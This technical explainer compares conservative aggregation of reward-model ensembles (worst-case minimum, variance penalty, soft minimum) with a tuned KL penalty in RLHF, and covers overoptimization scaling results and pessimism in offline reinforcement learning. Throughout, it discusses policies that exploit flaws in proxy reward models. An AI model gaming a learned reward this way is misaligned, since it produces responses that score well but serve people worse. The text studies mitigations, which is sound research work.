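# Conservative aggregation of reward model ensembles compared with a tuned KL penalty

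## Reward models, ensembles and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices by giving each response a score, and the language model is then trained to raise that score. The score is only a proxy for quality, learned from limited data, and training hard against it can produce bad responses that score well. One common remedy replaces the single reward model with an ensemble and combines the scores cautiously, so that a response earns less when the models disagree about it. The other, the KL penalty, keeps the reward model unchanged and subtracts a penalty from the score that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point. Because both remedies restrain training and experiments often combine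 them, it is hard to tell what the ensemble contributes.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

The training data consist of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from a public dataset. To a question about who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred the second answer. The comparison itself records only which answer won. To get scores out of such comparisons, the reward model relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, which assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y) and that

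P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal scores, annotators pick each one 50% of the time. With a gap of 1, they pick the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, which is equivalent to minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the data, where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. The network is usually a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number.

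The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding an amount C(x) that depends only on the prompt changes no prediction. The data therefore cannot determine the overall level of the scores. This is harmless with one reward model, but Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that if each of several models has a different offset, the minimum across them is meaningless, so they add a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

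### Optimizing against the reward

A policy is the language model seen as a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. The simplest way to optimize it against a reward model is best-of-n, which samples n responses and returns the one with the highest proxy reward (the score from the learned reward model or ensemble) without changing the policy's weights. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) updates the weights over thousands of steps. In each step, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses somewhat more probable while limiting how far the update can move the policy.

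In RLHF, PPO usually maximizes more than the reward. The standard objective is

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, the model before reinforcement learning, and β is the KL coefficient. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses that π generates. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π shifts probability onto responses that π_ref seldom produces. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. In practice, PPO uses the per-response reward r(x, y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety, since training without it can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

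The objective has an exact solution:

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. To check it, solve this equation for r and substitute the result into the objective, which for each prompt becomes β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π_β). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π_β.

The optimal policy therefore multiplies each response's probability under π_ref by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If π_ref produces two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 2, the optimal policy at β = 1 produces the higher-scoring one about 7 times as often. At β = 0.5 the ratio is about 55, and at β = 0.1 it is close to 500 million. Lowering β thus shifts probability to the highest-scoring responses, however rare they were under π_ref, though never to a response that π_ref could not produce. Raising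 β brings the policy back toward π_ref, until the reward hardly matters.

The formula also shows why the offset C(x) is harmless for a single reward model. The offset multiplies the weight of every response to a prompt by the same factor, which Z(x) then divides out. The formula depends on r and β only through their ratio, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value of β therefore means little without the scale of the rewards.

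Best-of-n has no β, so the number of samples, n, controls the divergence from the reference policy. That divergence is at most log n − (n−1)/n, or about 8.4 nats for n = 12,500, the largest n that was feasible for Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Raising this bound by one nat takes nearly three times as many samples. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, although many papers treat it as the exact divergence. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, for which the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close when every response is so improbable that the n samples almost never repeat, which is a reasonable assumption for long free-form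 text but not for short answers.

### Overoptimization and the gold-reward setup

Overoptimization is the stage of training at which the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Tracking it requires measuring true quality at many points along many training runs, and human judgments are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels and optimized policies against the proxies by PPO and by best-of-n. They then scored the results with the large model, whose score is the gold reward.

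The gold reward first rose with KL and then fell. For best-of-n, the curve d·(a − b·d) fitted the gold reward well, where d is the square root of the KL and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose this form from runs with n up to 1,000 before testing it at n up to 60,000, so its fit to the larger runs was a prediction. PPO used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, so KL values from the two methods cannot be compared.

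The fall in true reward would not occur if the proxy were the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise. Selecting for a high proxy would then select partly for noise, so the true reward would gain only the fraction Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(noise)) of what the proxy gains, but it would still rise. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise breaks these assumptions or some other failure is at work. One candidate is error that grows as the policy moves away from the training data, which an ensemble might detect.

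How far a policy can usefully be optimized against a proxy depends on the data used to train the proxy. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. In their theory, the gain in true reward is at most of the order of √min(K, log M), where K is the maximum KL allowed for the policy. Raising K can increase the gain until K reaches about log M. Beyond that, the amount of data limits the gain, and further optimization risks overoptimizing against the proxy. Log M only doubles over the range they tested, from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much data justifies about twice the KL.

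The measured peaks fit this well. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variance in peak gold reward, log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained only 80.3%. The peak for that proxy therefore grows slowly with M, but the fits don't settle whether it follows √log M or log M. The policies in these experiments came from best-of-n and from reweighting samples by exp(r/β), without reinforcement learning.

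All such results are limited by the accuracy of the gold model, which is itself a learned model. A response that it overrates counts as a good one. Its labels are also less noisy than human labels. Human annotators typically agree with one another between 60% and 75% of the time, so Coste and colleagues also ran their version of the setup with a quarter of the labels flipped.

### Ensembles and why their members disagree

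An ensemble is a set of models trained separately for the same task. Coste and colleagues used five reward models trained with identical data and settings but different random seeds, which determine the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. Using the spread of such models' predictions as a measure of uncertainty goes back to *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), and *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for reward models, calls ensembles the predominant approach. Some versions reduce computation by sharing one pretrained model and training only a small scoring head or adapter for each member. In every version, the spread is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data would remove, unlike the uncertainty from annotators' inconsistency.

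The disagreement is easiest to explain for a reward model whose score is linear, r(x, y) = η·φ(x, y), where φ is a fixed list of features of the response and η is a list of weights. As Liu and colleagues note, fitting this model is a logistic regression on the feature differences φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻). Each gradient step adds multiples of those differences to η. If no training pair differs in a given feature, such as how often a phrase repeats, the weight for that feature stays at its random starting value. Five ensemble members then have five arbitrary weights for repetition. These weights hardly affect the members' disagreement on responses like those in the training data, but they dominate the scores of a response that repeats a phrase two hundred times, and the gap between members grows in proportion to the repetition.

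Large networks are not linear, but *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) describes the same situation in general terms. Several parameter settings usually predict a finite training set about equally well, but they may make different predictions on new inputs. The random seed can greatly affect these predictions. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) reported that networks with different random initializations learn functions that make different predictions, whereas models sampled along a single training run can have very different weights and still make similar predictions.

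Optimization then moves the policy toward such inputs. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, with five fine-tuning runs from each of five pretraining runs. The 25 largest summarization models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a mean of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when picking the best of 16 summaries, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. As policies trained with PPO, the rank correlation between the reward models' scores fell, most of all at low β.

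Disagreement between ensemble members may not identify the bad responses. It does so only where the members err in different ways, because an error they all share does not widen the spread of their scores. Gleave and Irving measured the rank correlation between disagreement and error and never found it above 0.36. They suspect it was low because all their members started from the same pretrained language model.

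### The tuned KL baseline

An ensemble rule combines the members' scores into one number, for instance by taking the lowest score or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean. That number replaces r in the objective. If a policy trained this way beats one trained on a single reward model without a KL penalty, the result shows only that some caution is better than none. To credit the ensemble, one needs to compare it with a single reward model and a well-tuned KL penalty.

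The tuned KL baseline is the best result from training against a single reward model at many values of β. Coste and colleagues ran such a sweep and, in their main PPO comparison, showed each method at the KL penalty that gave it the highest final gold reward. This means the ensemble's β was tuned too, as it should be. A β borrowed from another project would make a weak baseline, because the best value depends on the scale of the rewards and, if Aouad and colleagues are right, on the amount of preference data. Tuning by gold reward makes every method look somewhat better than it would in practice, where there is no gold model and testing each β requires a training run and a round of human evaluation.

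An ensemble rule changes the reward r, while tuning the KL penalty changes its coefficient β. With r fixed, varying β moves the policy, which is proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β), between the reference policy and the top-scoring response. Whatever the value of β, if two responses to a prompt have different rewards, the one with the higher reward gains more probability relative to π_ref. An ensemble rule can reverse that order, but it can also keep the order and only compress the rewards, which has much the same effect as a larger β.

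## What each aggregation rule computes

An aggregation rule combines the scores r₁, …, r_K that the K members of an ensemble give a response. Coste and colleagues compared the mean, the minimum and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the mean, the median, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation. Both groups mostly used ensembles of five members. The rules can rank the same responses differently, and every rule except the mean gives arbitrary rankings if the members' scores have different zero points.

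### Five rules on three responses

The mean, μ̂ = (r₁ + … + r_K)/K, relies on errors cancelling. If five members err independently, the standard deviation of their average error is less than half that of a single member's error. But Coste and colleagues point out that the mean is not conservative. If one of five members overrates a response by 10 points, the mean rises by 2 points, and a policy can gain those 2 points by producing more such responses.

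The median is the middle score. In an ensemble of five, one or two extreme scores cannot move it outside the range of the other members' scores, which is why Eisenstein and colleagues tried it as a robust estimate of the true reward. For the same reason, a minority that is right has little effect on it. If two of the five members give a response an extremely low score, the median is the same as if they had scored it just below the middle.

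Worst-case optimization (WCO) uses the minimum, min_i r_i, which overrates a response only if every member does. However, a single member that underrates a good response lowers its reward, and Coste and colleagues acknowledge that WCO can reduce performance for this reason.

Uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO) uses

μ̂ − λ·σ̂², with σ̂² = (1/K)·Σ(r_i − μ̂)²,

where λ is the variance weight. If one faulty member overrates a response, its score lies far from the others and the variance is large, so the penalty takes back some or all of the gain. However, the variance is equally large when one member is far below the rest. Mean minus standard deviation, μ̂ − σ̂, follows the same idea, but its penalty grows in proportion to the gaps between members instead of their squares.

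The table applies all five rules to three responses to one prompt. The column headings give the scores of members 1, 2 and 3, in that order. Response A gets similar scores from all three members, B gets one very high score, and C gets one low score.

| Rule | A: 1, 2, 3 | B: 0, 1, 8 | C: 3, 3, −1 | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 3.00 | 1.67 | B |
| Median | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | C |
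| Minimum (WCO) | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 | A |
| Mean minus variance (UWO, λ = 0.5) | 1.67 | −3.33 | −0.11 | A |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 1.18 | −0.56 | −0.22 | A |

The mean ranks B first because member 3 gives it an 8. The median ranks C first because two members give it a 3. The three cautious rules all rank A first, but WCO puts B second and both penalties put C second. The right order depends on whether the 8 or the −1 is the mistake, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. None of the rules protects against an error that all three members share.

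UWO gives B a reward of −3.33, although no member scored it below 0. If member 3 had given B a 1 instead of an 8, the reward would have been 0.56, so the higher score made the reward much lower. When one score r_i rises by a small amount, the mean rises by 1/K of that amount and the variance changes by 2(r_i − μ̂)/K of it. The reward therefore falls whenever r_i is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean, which is 1 point at λ = 0.5. UWO can also rank a response below one that every member scored lower. A response with scores of 4, 5 and 12 gets a UWO reward of 0.67, while A, whose highest score is 3, gets 1.67. Mean minus standard deviation has a milder form of the same defect, as its reward of −0.56 for B shows. The mean, the median and the minimum never fall when a member's score rises.

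### Aligning the members' scores

The example assumes that a score of 2 means the same thing for every member. Preference data do not guarantee this, because they do not determine each member's offset C(x).

Suppose that member 1 scores every response to this prompt 10 points lower. The mean falls by 3.33 for all three responses, and B stays first. The top response changes from C to A under the median, and from A to C under WCO, UWO and mean minus standard deviation. WCO now uses only member 1's scores, because they are the lowest for every response. Offsets change the variance of the scores by adding their own variance, which is the same for every response, and twice their covariance with the scores, which differs between responses. Eisenstein and colleagues' warning about unaligned scores therefore applies to UWO and mean minus standard deviation as well as to the minimum and the median.

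The penalty that they add to the training loss to align the scores is

η·E[(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²],

with η = 0.01. (Their paper prints the term with a plus sign in an objective that training maximizes, which would push the scores away from zero, so it must be meant as a deduction.) Adding an offset C to both scores changes their sum by 2C and leaves their difference alone. The penalty is therefore smallest when zero lies halfway between the two scores, and for a single pair this does not interfere with fitting the preference. Members trained on the same pairs then share a zero point, roughly the level of an average training response to that prompt. For prompts outside the training data, the alignment is only as good as the members' generalization. Eisenstein and colleagues did not need the penalty for their factuality task, where the reward models learned from labels on single responses,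 because such labels leave no offset free.

Coste and colleagues do not describe a step for aligning the ensemble members' offsets. The members started from the same fine-tuned language model and were trained on the same pairs, so their offsets may have ended up close, but the training loss does not ensure this.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) aligns the scores after training. Its ensemble consists of policies instead of reward models, each trained directly on its own share of the comparisons. Such a policy π_m implies a reward of β·log(π_m(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which is correct only up to an offset. For each member, Barla and colleagues average this log-ratio over responses to the same prompt in the data that member has not seen, and subtract the average from the log-ratio of the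 response being scored. They then take the minimum across members. Like the penalty of Eisenstein and colleagues, this gives an average response in the data a score of zero, but it requires other responses to the same prompt.

Standardizing within a prompt removes the offset exactly. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) does this for a related problem, in which the scores come from different criteria, such as whether a medical answer is accurate or complete, instead of from several estimates of the same quality. It samples a group of responses to each prompt. For each criterion, it subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction cancels any offset common to all responses to the prompt. But if a reward model barely distinguishes the responses in a group, dividing by its small standard deviation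 makes its tiny differences count as much as another model's large ones.

### The units of the variance weight

Multiplying every score by s multiplies the mean, median, minimum and standard deviation by s, but the variance by s². Keeping the same ranking under UWO therefore requires dividing λ by s. In the example, UWO ranks A above B only if λ is greater than 1/12, so A ranks first at λ = 0.5. If all scores were ten times smaller, λ = 0.5 would put B first, as the mean does, because the penalty would shrink a hundredfold and the mean only tenfold.

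Coste and colleagues found λ = 0.5 best for their best-of-n runs, but that value does not carry over to reward models whose scores have a different spread. It also depends slightly on how the variance is defined. They divide the sum of squared deviations by K, whereas the usual unbiased estimate divides by K − 1. With five ensemble members, their λ = 0.5 is equivalent to λ = 0.4 with the unbiased estimate.

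A weight on the standard deviation has no units, so it can stay the same when the rewards are rescaled. The KL coefficient β has to scale with the rewards under every aggregation rule. UWO penalizes the variance rather than the standard deviation, so if all rewards double, a user of UWO has to double β and halve λ.

### What five scores can estimate

The size of the ensemble acts as a hyperparameter in WCO, although Coste and colleagues count having no hyperparameter to tune as a major advantage of the method. Suppose the members' scores for a response are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. WCO's reward, the lowest of the K scores, then has an expected value of μ − c_K·σ, where c_K is 0.56 for two members, 0.85 for three, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Going from five members to ten makes the average deduction a third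 larger, whereas UWO's average penalty stays the same if it uses the unbiased variance.

An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, used this relationship to explain why taking the minimum works in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset. They interpret the minimum as a lower confidence bound, a deliberately low estimate of an action's value. Their approximation for c_K gives 1.19 at K = 5, slightly above the exact value. On one simulated locomotion task, they needed 500 networks for stable learning, which puts the minimum about 3 standard deviations below the mean. They attribute the need for so many networks to predictions that changed in nearly the same way as actions moved away from the data. This made σ too small, and adding networks compensated by raising c_K.

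The 1.16 is only an average. Under the same Gaussian assumption, retraining the ensemble with five new seeds would typically change the minimum by about 0.67σ and the mean by 0.45σ. Subtracting 1.16 estimated standard deviations from the mean would give a score that typically changes by about 0.61σ, only slightly less than WCO, because five scores give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. The five members stay fixed during training, so this noise does not average out over the steps. A policy can raise its reward by moving toward responses whose five scores happen to be too high or too close together.

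The variance is even harder to estimate. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the relative error of the estimate for Gaussian scores as √(2/(K − 1)), or about 71% for five members. If the true variance is 1, estimates of 0.3 and 1.7 are both unsurprising. Reducing the error to 20% would take 51 members. With five members, the standard deviation has a relative error of about 36%, so the penalty in mean minus standard deviation is about half as noisy, relative to its size, as the variance penalty in UWO.

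### The soft minimum

Hahami and colleagues derive a single rule that has the mean, WCO and UWO as special cases. They treat the reward of a response as uncertain, with a probability distribution p. For an ensemble, p assigns probability 1/K to each member's score. They then imagine an adversary who replaces p with another distribution Q to make the expected reward as low as possible, but who has to pay β·KL(Q‖p) for the change. The reward given to the response is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

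r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q‖p) }.

Apart from the sign of the reward, this is the problem that the policy solves in RLHF, where the maximum is β·log Z, with Z the normalizing constant of the optimal policy. The adversary maximizes E_Q[−r] − β·KL(Q‖p), so the best choice of Q is proportional to p(r)·exp(−r/β), and Z = E_p[exp(−r/β)]. Since the adversary's maximum is β·log Z, the minimum above is its negative:

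r̃ = −β·log E_p[exp(−r/β)] = −β·log((1/K)·Σ exp(−r_i/β)).

This formula is a soft minimum. For response B at β = 1, the adversary puts 73% of the probability on the score of 0, 27% on the score of 1 and almost none on the score of 8. That lowers the expected reward from 3 to 0.27, and adding the KL penalty of 0.51 gives an r̃ of about 0.79.

As β grows, changing p becomes too expensive, Q returns to p, and r̃ approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the change becomes free, so the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score and r̃ approaches the minimum, which is WCO. One can see how fast by factoring out the lowest score r_min:

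r̃ = r_min − β·log((1/K)·Σ exp(−(r_i − r_min)/β)).

The sum is at most K, and it is at least 1 because the lowest-scoring member contributes exactly 1. The soft minimum therefore lies between r_min and r_min + β·log K, and it never exceeds the mean. Unlike UWO, it always rises when a member's score rises.

This rule is cautious because it assumes an adversary, not because the rewards are uncertain. Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian version without an adversary. It treats a response as optimal with probability proportional to exp(r/β) and averages this probability over the possible rewards. The result is +β·log E_p[exp(r/β)], which is never below the mean, so disagreement between members raises the reward. A designer therefore needs a further reason to prefer the pessimistic formula, for example that optimization tends to find responses that a reward model overrates.

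### The Gaussian case and its missing floor

If p is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², then E_p[exp(−r/β)] = exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the soft minimum becomes

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β).

This is UWO with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions, the formula gives only the first terms of a series. The next term is +κ₃/(6β²), where κ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean. This term is positive for B, whose outlier is high, and negative for C, whose outlier is low. UWO omits this term, so it does not distinguish an unusually favorable member from an unusually critical one. The table compares the exact soft minimum with the Gaussian formula for the three example responses.

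| | A: 1, 2, 3 | B: 0, 1, 8 | C: 3, 3, −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| Soft minimum, β = 1 | 1.69 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| Gaussian formula, β = 1 (λ = 0.5) | 1.67 | −3.33 | −0.11 |
| Soft minimum, β = 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| Gaussian formula, β = 0.1 (λ = 5) | −1.33 | −60.33 | −16.11 |

At β = 1, the two formulas agree well for A and reasonably well for C, but they differ by more than 4 points for B and rank B and C in opposite orders. At β = 0.1, the Gaussian formula gives each response a value below its lowest score, including −60 for B.

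This happens because a Gaussian distribution has no lowest value. Fitting one to B's scores gives a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 3.56, which puts about a fifth of the probability below zero, where no member scored the response. A small β barely limits how far the adversary can shift probability into that tail, so the penalty σ²/(2β) grows without limit as β approaches 0. With the actual scores, the adversary cannot push the result below 0. In general, the Gaussian formula falls below every member's score once β is smaller than σ²/(2(μ − r_min)). This threshold is 0.33 for A, 0.67 for C and 2.1 for B.

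Hahami and colleagues illustrate this problem with a hypothetical ensemble of ten members, eight of which give a response a high score while two give it a low one. They still recommend the Gaussian formula as the default for small ensembles, because five or ten scores are too few to estimate κ₃ and the later terms. The exact formula also has problems with small ensembles. At small β it depends almost entirely on the lowest score, and on average it is less pessimistic than the same formula applied to the full distribution, because a few members' scores will seldom include the worst plausible one. But unlike the Gaussian formula's errors, these errors are bounded by the scores the members actually gave.

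### One coefficient for two purposes

Hahami and colleagues use the same coefficient, β, for the adversary's penalty for changing the reward distribution in the derivation and the policy's penalty for leaving π_ref in the RLHF objective. They say they do this for simplicity, since the two coefficients play distinct roles and need not be equal. They mention the more general choice of c·β for the adversary, where c sets the degree of pessimism. The variance weight is then 1/(2cβ), so the theory has one free parameter, c, where UWO has λ. Fixing c at 1 removes this parameter but does not show that 1 is the right value.

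The formula does get the units right, since doubling β automatically halves λ = 1/(2β).

In their main PPO comparison, Coste and colleagues ran UWO with β = 0.01 and λ = 0.5, but the formula would set λ to 50, a hundred times as much. With λ at 50, if the true variance between members were 0.04 (a standard deviation of 0.2), the penalty would be 2 points, and with five members its typical error would be about 1.4 points. Hahami and colleagues note that a freely chosen λ may compensate for a badly calibrated variance, and that calibration becomes essential once the theory fixes λ. The exact soft minimum behaves better at β = 0.01, but with five members it is never more than 0.016 above the lowest score, so it is practically the same as WCO. The formula turns into the mean only when β is so large that the policy hardly moves from π_ref. Averaging an ensemble and training with a small KL penalty,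 as Coste and colleagues also did, therefore amounts to using a very large β for aggregation and a small one for the KL penalty.

Hahami and colleagues report no experiment, so they have not tested whether λ = 1/(2β) works better than a tuned λ or than WCO. The nearest evidence comes from Montero and colleagues, who used the same soft minimum to combine standardized scores on 5 to 17 criteria for medical answers. They chose its coefficient separately from the KL coefficient, which stayed at 0.04. During training, they gradually moved the rule from near the mean toward the minimum. They trained policies with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and evaluated them on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. The table shows the final scores, averaged over five training runs.

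| Rule | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.111 | 0.022 | 0.042 |
| Minimum | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.157 |
| Mean minus variance (λ = 1) | 0.023 | 0.160 | 0.153 |
| Soft minimum | 0.154 | 0.152 | 0.217 |

The soft minimum was the only rule that performed well at all three sizes. The variance penalty did slightly better at 7 billion parameters, where Montero and colleagues had chosen the settings for both rules, but with the same λ it did worst of all at 3 billion. Some of these averages are uncertain, with standard deviations of up to 0.08 between runs, and the rules were much closer together at each run's best checkpoint. The setting also favors caution more than an ensemble does, because an answer that scores badly on completeness probably is incomplete, whereas a low score from one of five reward models that measure the same quality may just be that model's error.

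Montero and colleagues also tested the effect of an unreliable score by adding random label noise at a rate of 0.5 to one criterion in runs with the smallest policy. Under the minimum, that criterion's share of the total weight rose to 2.1 times an equal share, because a noisy score is often the lowest. Under the soft minimum, it rose to only 1.2 times an equal share. They found no measurable effect on the final HealthBench scores. For a reward ensemble, the same arithmetic means WCO gives the most influence to the member with the noisiest scores.

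## The pessimism principle of offline reinforcement learning

An agent in offline reinforcement learning learns from a fixed dataset, so it cannot try new actions and observe the results. RLHF is in much the same position once the annotators have finished, because the policy keeps producing new responses but no new comparisons are collected. The pessimism principle is to choose the policy with the highest lower confidence bound on its value, and there are proofs of how well this works. WCO and UWO look like applications of the principle, but whether the proofs extend to them depends on what the proofs require of a lower bound.

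### Why the highest estimate misleads

The simplest case is a bandit, a choice between several actions, called arms, each of which gives a random reward. A log records the rewards from past pulls of each arm, and the task is to pick one arm permanently. The obvious method is to average each arm's recorded rewards and pick the arm with the highest average. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) analyzes this method for rewards that equal the arm's true mean plus Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. The average over N(a) pulls of arm a then has a standard deviation of 1/√N(a), which is 0.05 for 400 pulls and 1 for a single pull.

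Each arm's average reward is an unbiased estimate of its true mean, but the highest of these averages tends to be too high. Suppose one arm has a true mean of 0.5 and 400 recorded pulls, while ten others have a true mean of 0 and one pull each. The highest of the ten single pulls is 1.54 on average, and the good arm has the highest average less than 3% of the time. The method nearly always picks a bad arm because that arm has so little data. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation. The same data determine both the errors and the choice, so the method tends to choose an arm whose average is too high. If the choice did not depend on the data, the chosen arm's error would be zero on average.

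### The 2Γ bound

Let r(a) be the true mean of arm a, r̂(a) its estimate, and Γ(a) a number large enough that |r̂(a) − r(a)| ≤ Γ(a) for every arm. The pessimism principle picks the arm â with the highest lower bound r̂(a) − Γ(a). If a* is the arm that is truly best, then

r(â) ≥ r̂(â) − Γ(â)

≥ r̂(a*) − Γ(a*)

≥ r(a*) − 2Γ(a*).

The first and third lines use the error bound, and the second holds because â has the highest lower bound. The chosen arm is therefore worse than the best one by at most 2Γ(a*), twice the uncertainty of the best arm, however little data the other arms have. If â is instead the arm with the highest estimate, the same reasoning gives only r(â) ≥ r(a*) − Γ(a*) − Γ(â), and Γ(â) may be very large because choosing this way tends to select arms with few pulls.

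The table gives an example with four arms and Γ(a) = 3/√N(a). Each estimate then has a 99.7% chance of being within Γ(a) of the true value, and the chance that all four are this close is at least 98.9%.

| Arm | Pulls | True mean | Estimate | Γ | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.50 | −0.70 |
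| 4 | 1 | 0.00 | 1.40 | 3.00 | −1.60 |

Arm 4 has the highest estimate, and choosing it loses 0.60 compared with arm 2, the best arm. The pessimistic choice is arm 1, which has the highest lower bound, and it loses 0.10. This is well below the maximum loss the guarantee allows, 2Γ(a*) = 0.60.

With only one pull of arm 2, the guarantee would allow a loss of 6 and be worthless. But the proof doesn't require a* to be the best arm, so any other arm can take its place. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) points out that one can compare the choice with any arm that has a decent mean and a small interval. In this example, the choice is at most 0.30 worse than arm 1.

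The proof requires that the estimate of a* be no more than Γ(a*) too low and that the estimate of the chosen arm, â, be no more than Γ(â) too high. Because the choice of â depends on the data, the limit on overestimates must hold for all arms at once.

### Single-policy coverage

Jin and colleagues extend the result from single choices to sequences of them. Their algorithm works backward from the last step h = H to the first, subtracts Γ_h from the estimated value of every action in every state, and picks the action with the highest result. The policy that comes out loses at most

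2·Σ_h E_π*[Γ_h(s_h, a_h)],

where the expectation runs over the states and actions that the optimal policy π* would visit. RLHF usually treats a whole response as one action and the prompt as the state. There is then only one step, and the bound becomes twice the average uncertainty of the responses that the optimal policy would give.

Counting pulls is no use for language, because nearly every response is new. If the reward is linear in known features φ, Jin and colleagues use

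Γ = c·√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), with Λ = I + Σφφᵀ,

where c is a constant, I the identity matrix, and the sum runs over the actions in the data. When every arm has a feature of its own, this reduces to c/√(N(a) + 1), which is the bandit formula with one extra pull. When actions share features, a new response can have a small Γ as long as the data contain enough variety in the features it has. For linear problems, no method can improve on the resulting guarantee by more than factors that depend on the number of features and of steps. The learned policy also doesn't have to stay close to the policy that collected the data, a restriction that many earlier methods imposed.

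Coverage is how well the data represent what a given policy would do. A common measure is the concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio between how often the policy takes an action and how often the data contain it. If the data contain a good response 1% of the time and a policy always gives that response, the coefficient is 100. In Jiang and Xie's bounds, the error grows with √(C/n), where C is the coefficient and n is the number of samples, so this policy needs 100 times as much data as one with a coefficient of 1 to reach the same error bound. Steier (2025) states in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that when the coefficient is infinite, a learner cannot reliably improve its policy without further assumptions.

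Without pessimism, the guarantees depend on the largest coefficient of any policy that training might return. The data must then cover every bad policy well enough to show that it is bad, which Jiang and Xie call all-policy coverage. With pessimism, the data need to cover only one good policy, which is called single-policy coverage, and the learned policy is then nearly as good as that policy or better. In RLHF, annotators would have to compare responses like those of a good policy, but not every kind of nonsense that a reward model might overrate.

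### Does ensemble disagreement bound the error?

All this depends on Γ, which Jin and colleagues require to bound the error for every state and action simultaneously with probability at least 1 − ξ, for some small ξ. They prove that their formula for Γ does so for linear problems. In an ensemble, the amount a rule deducts from the mean takes the place of Γ. This amount is μ̂ − min_i r_i for WCO and λ·σ̂² for UWO, and neither comes with a proof that it bounds the error in this way.

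Suppose that five ensemble members learn from the same log of the four arms with different random seeds. Each computes the same averages, so all five give arm 4 an estimate of 1.40. Their disagreement is zero, and the mean, WCO and UWO all pick arm 4. Arm 4's one reward was a lucky draw, but varying the seeds does not expose this because every member learned from that draw.

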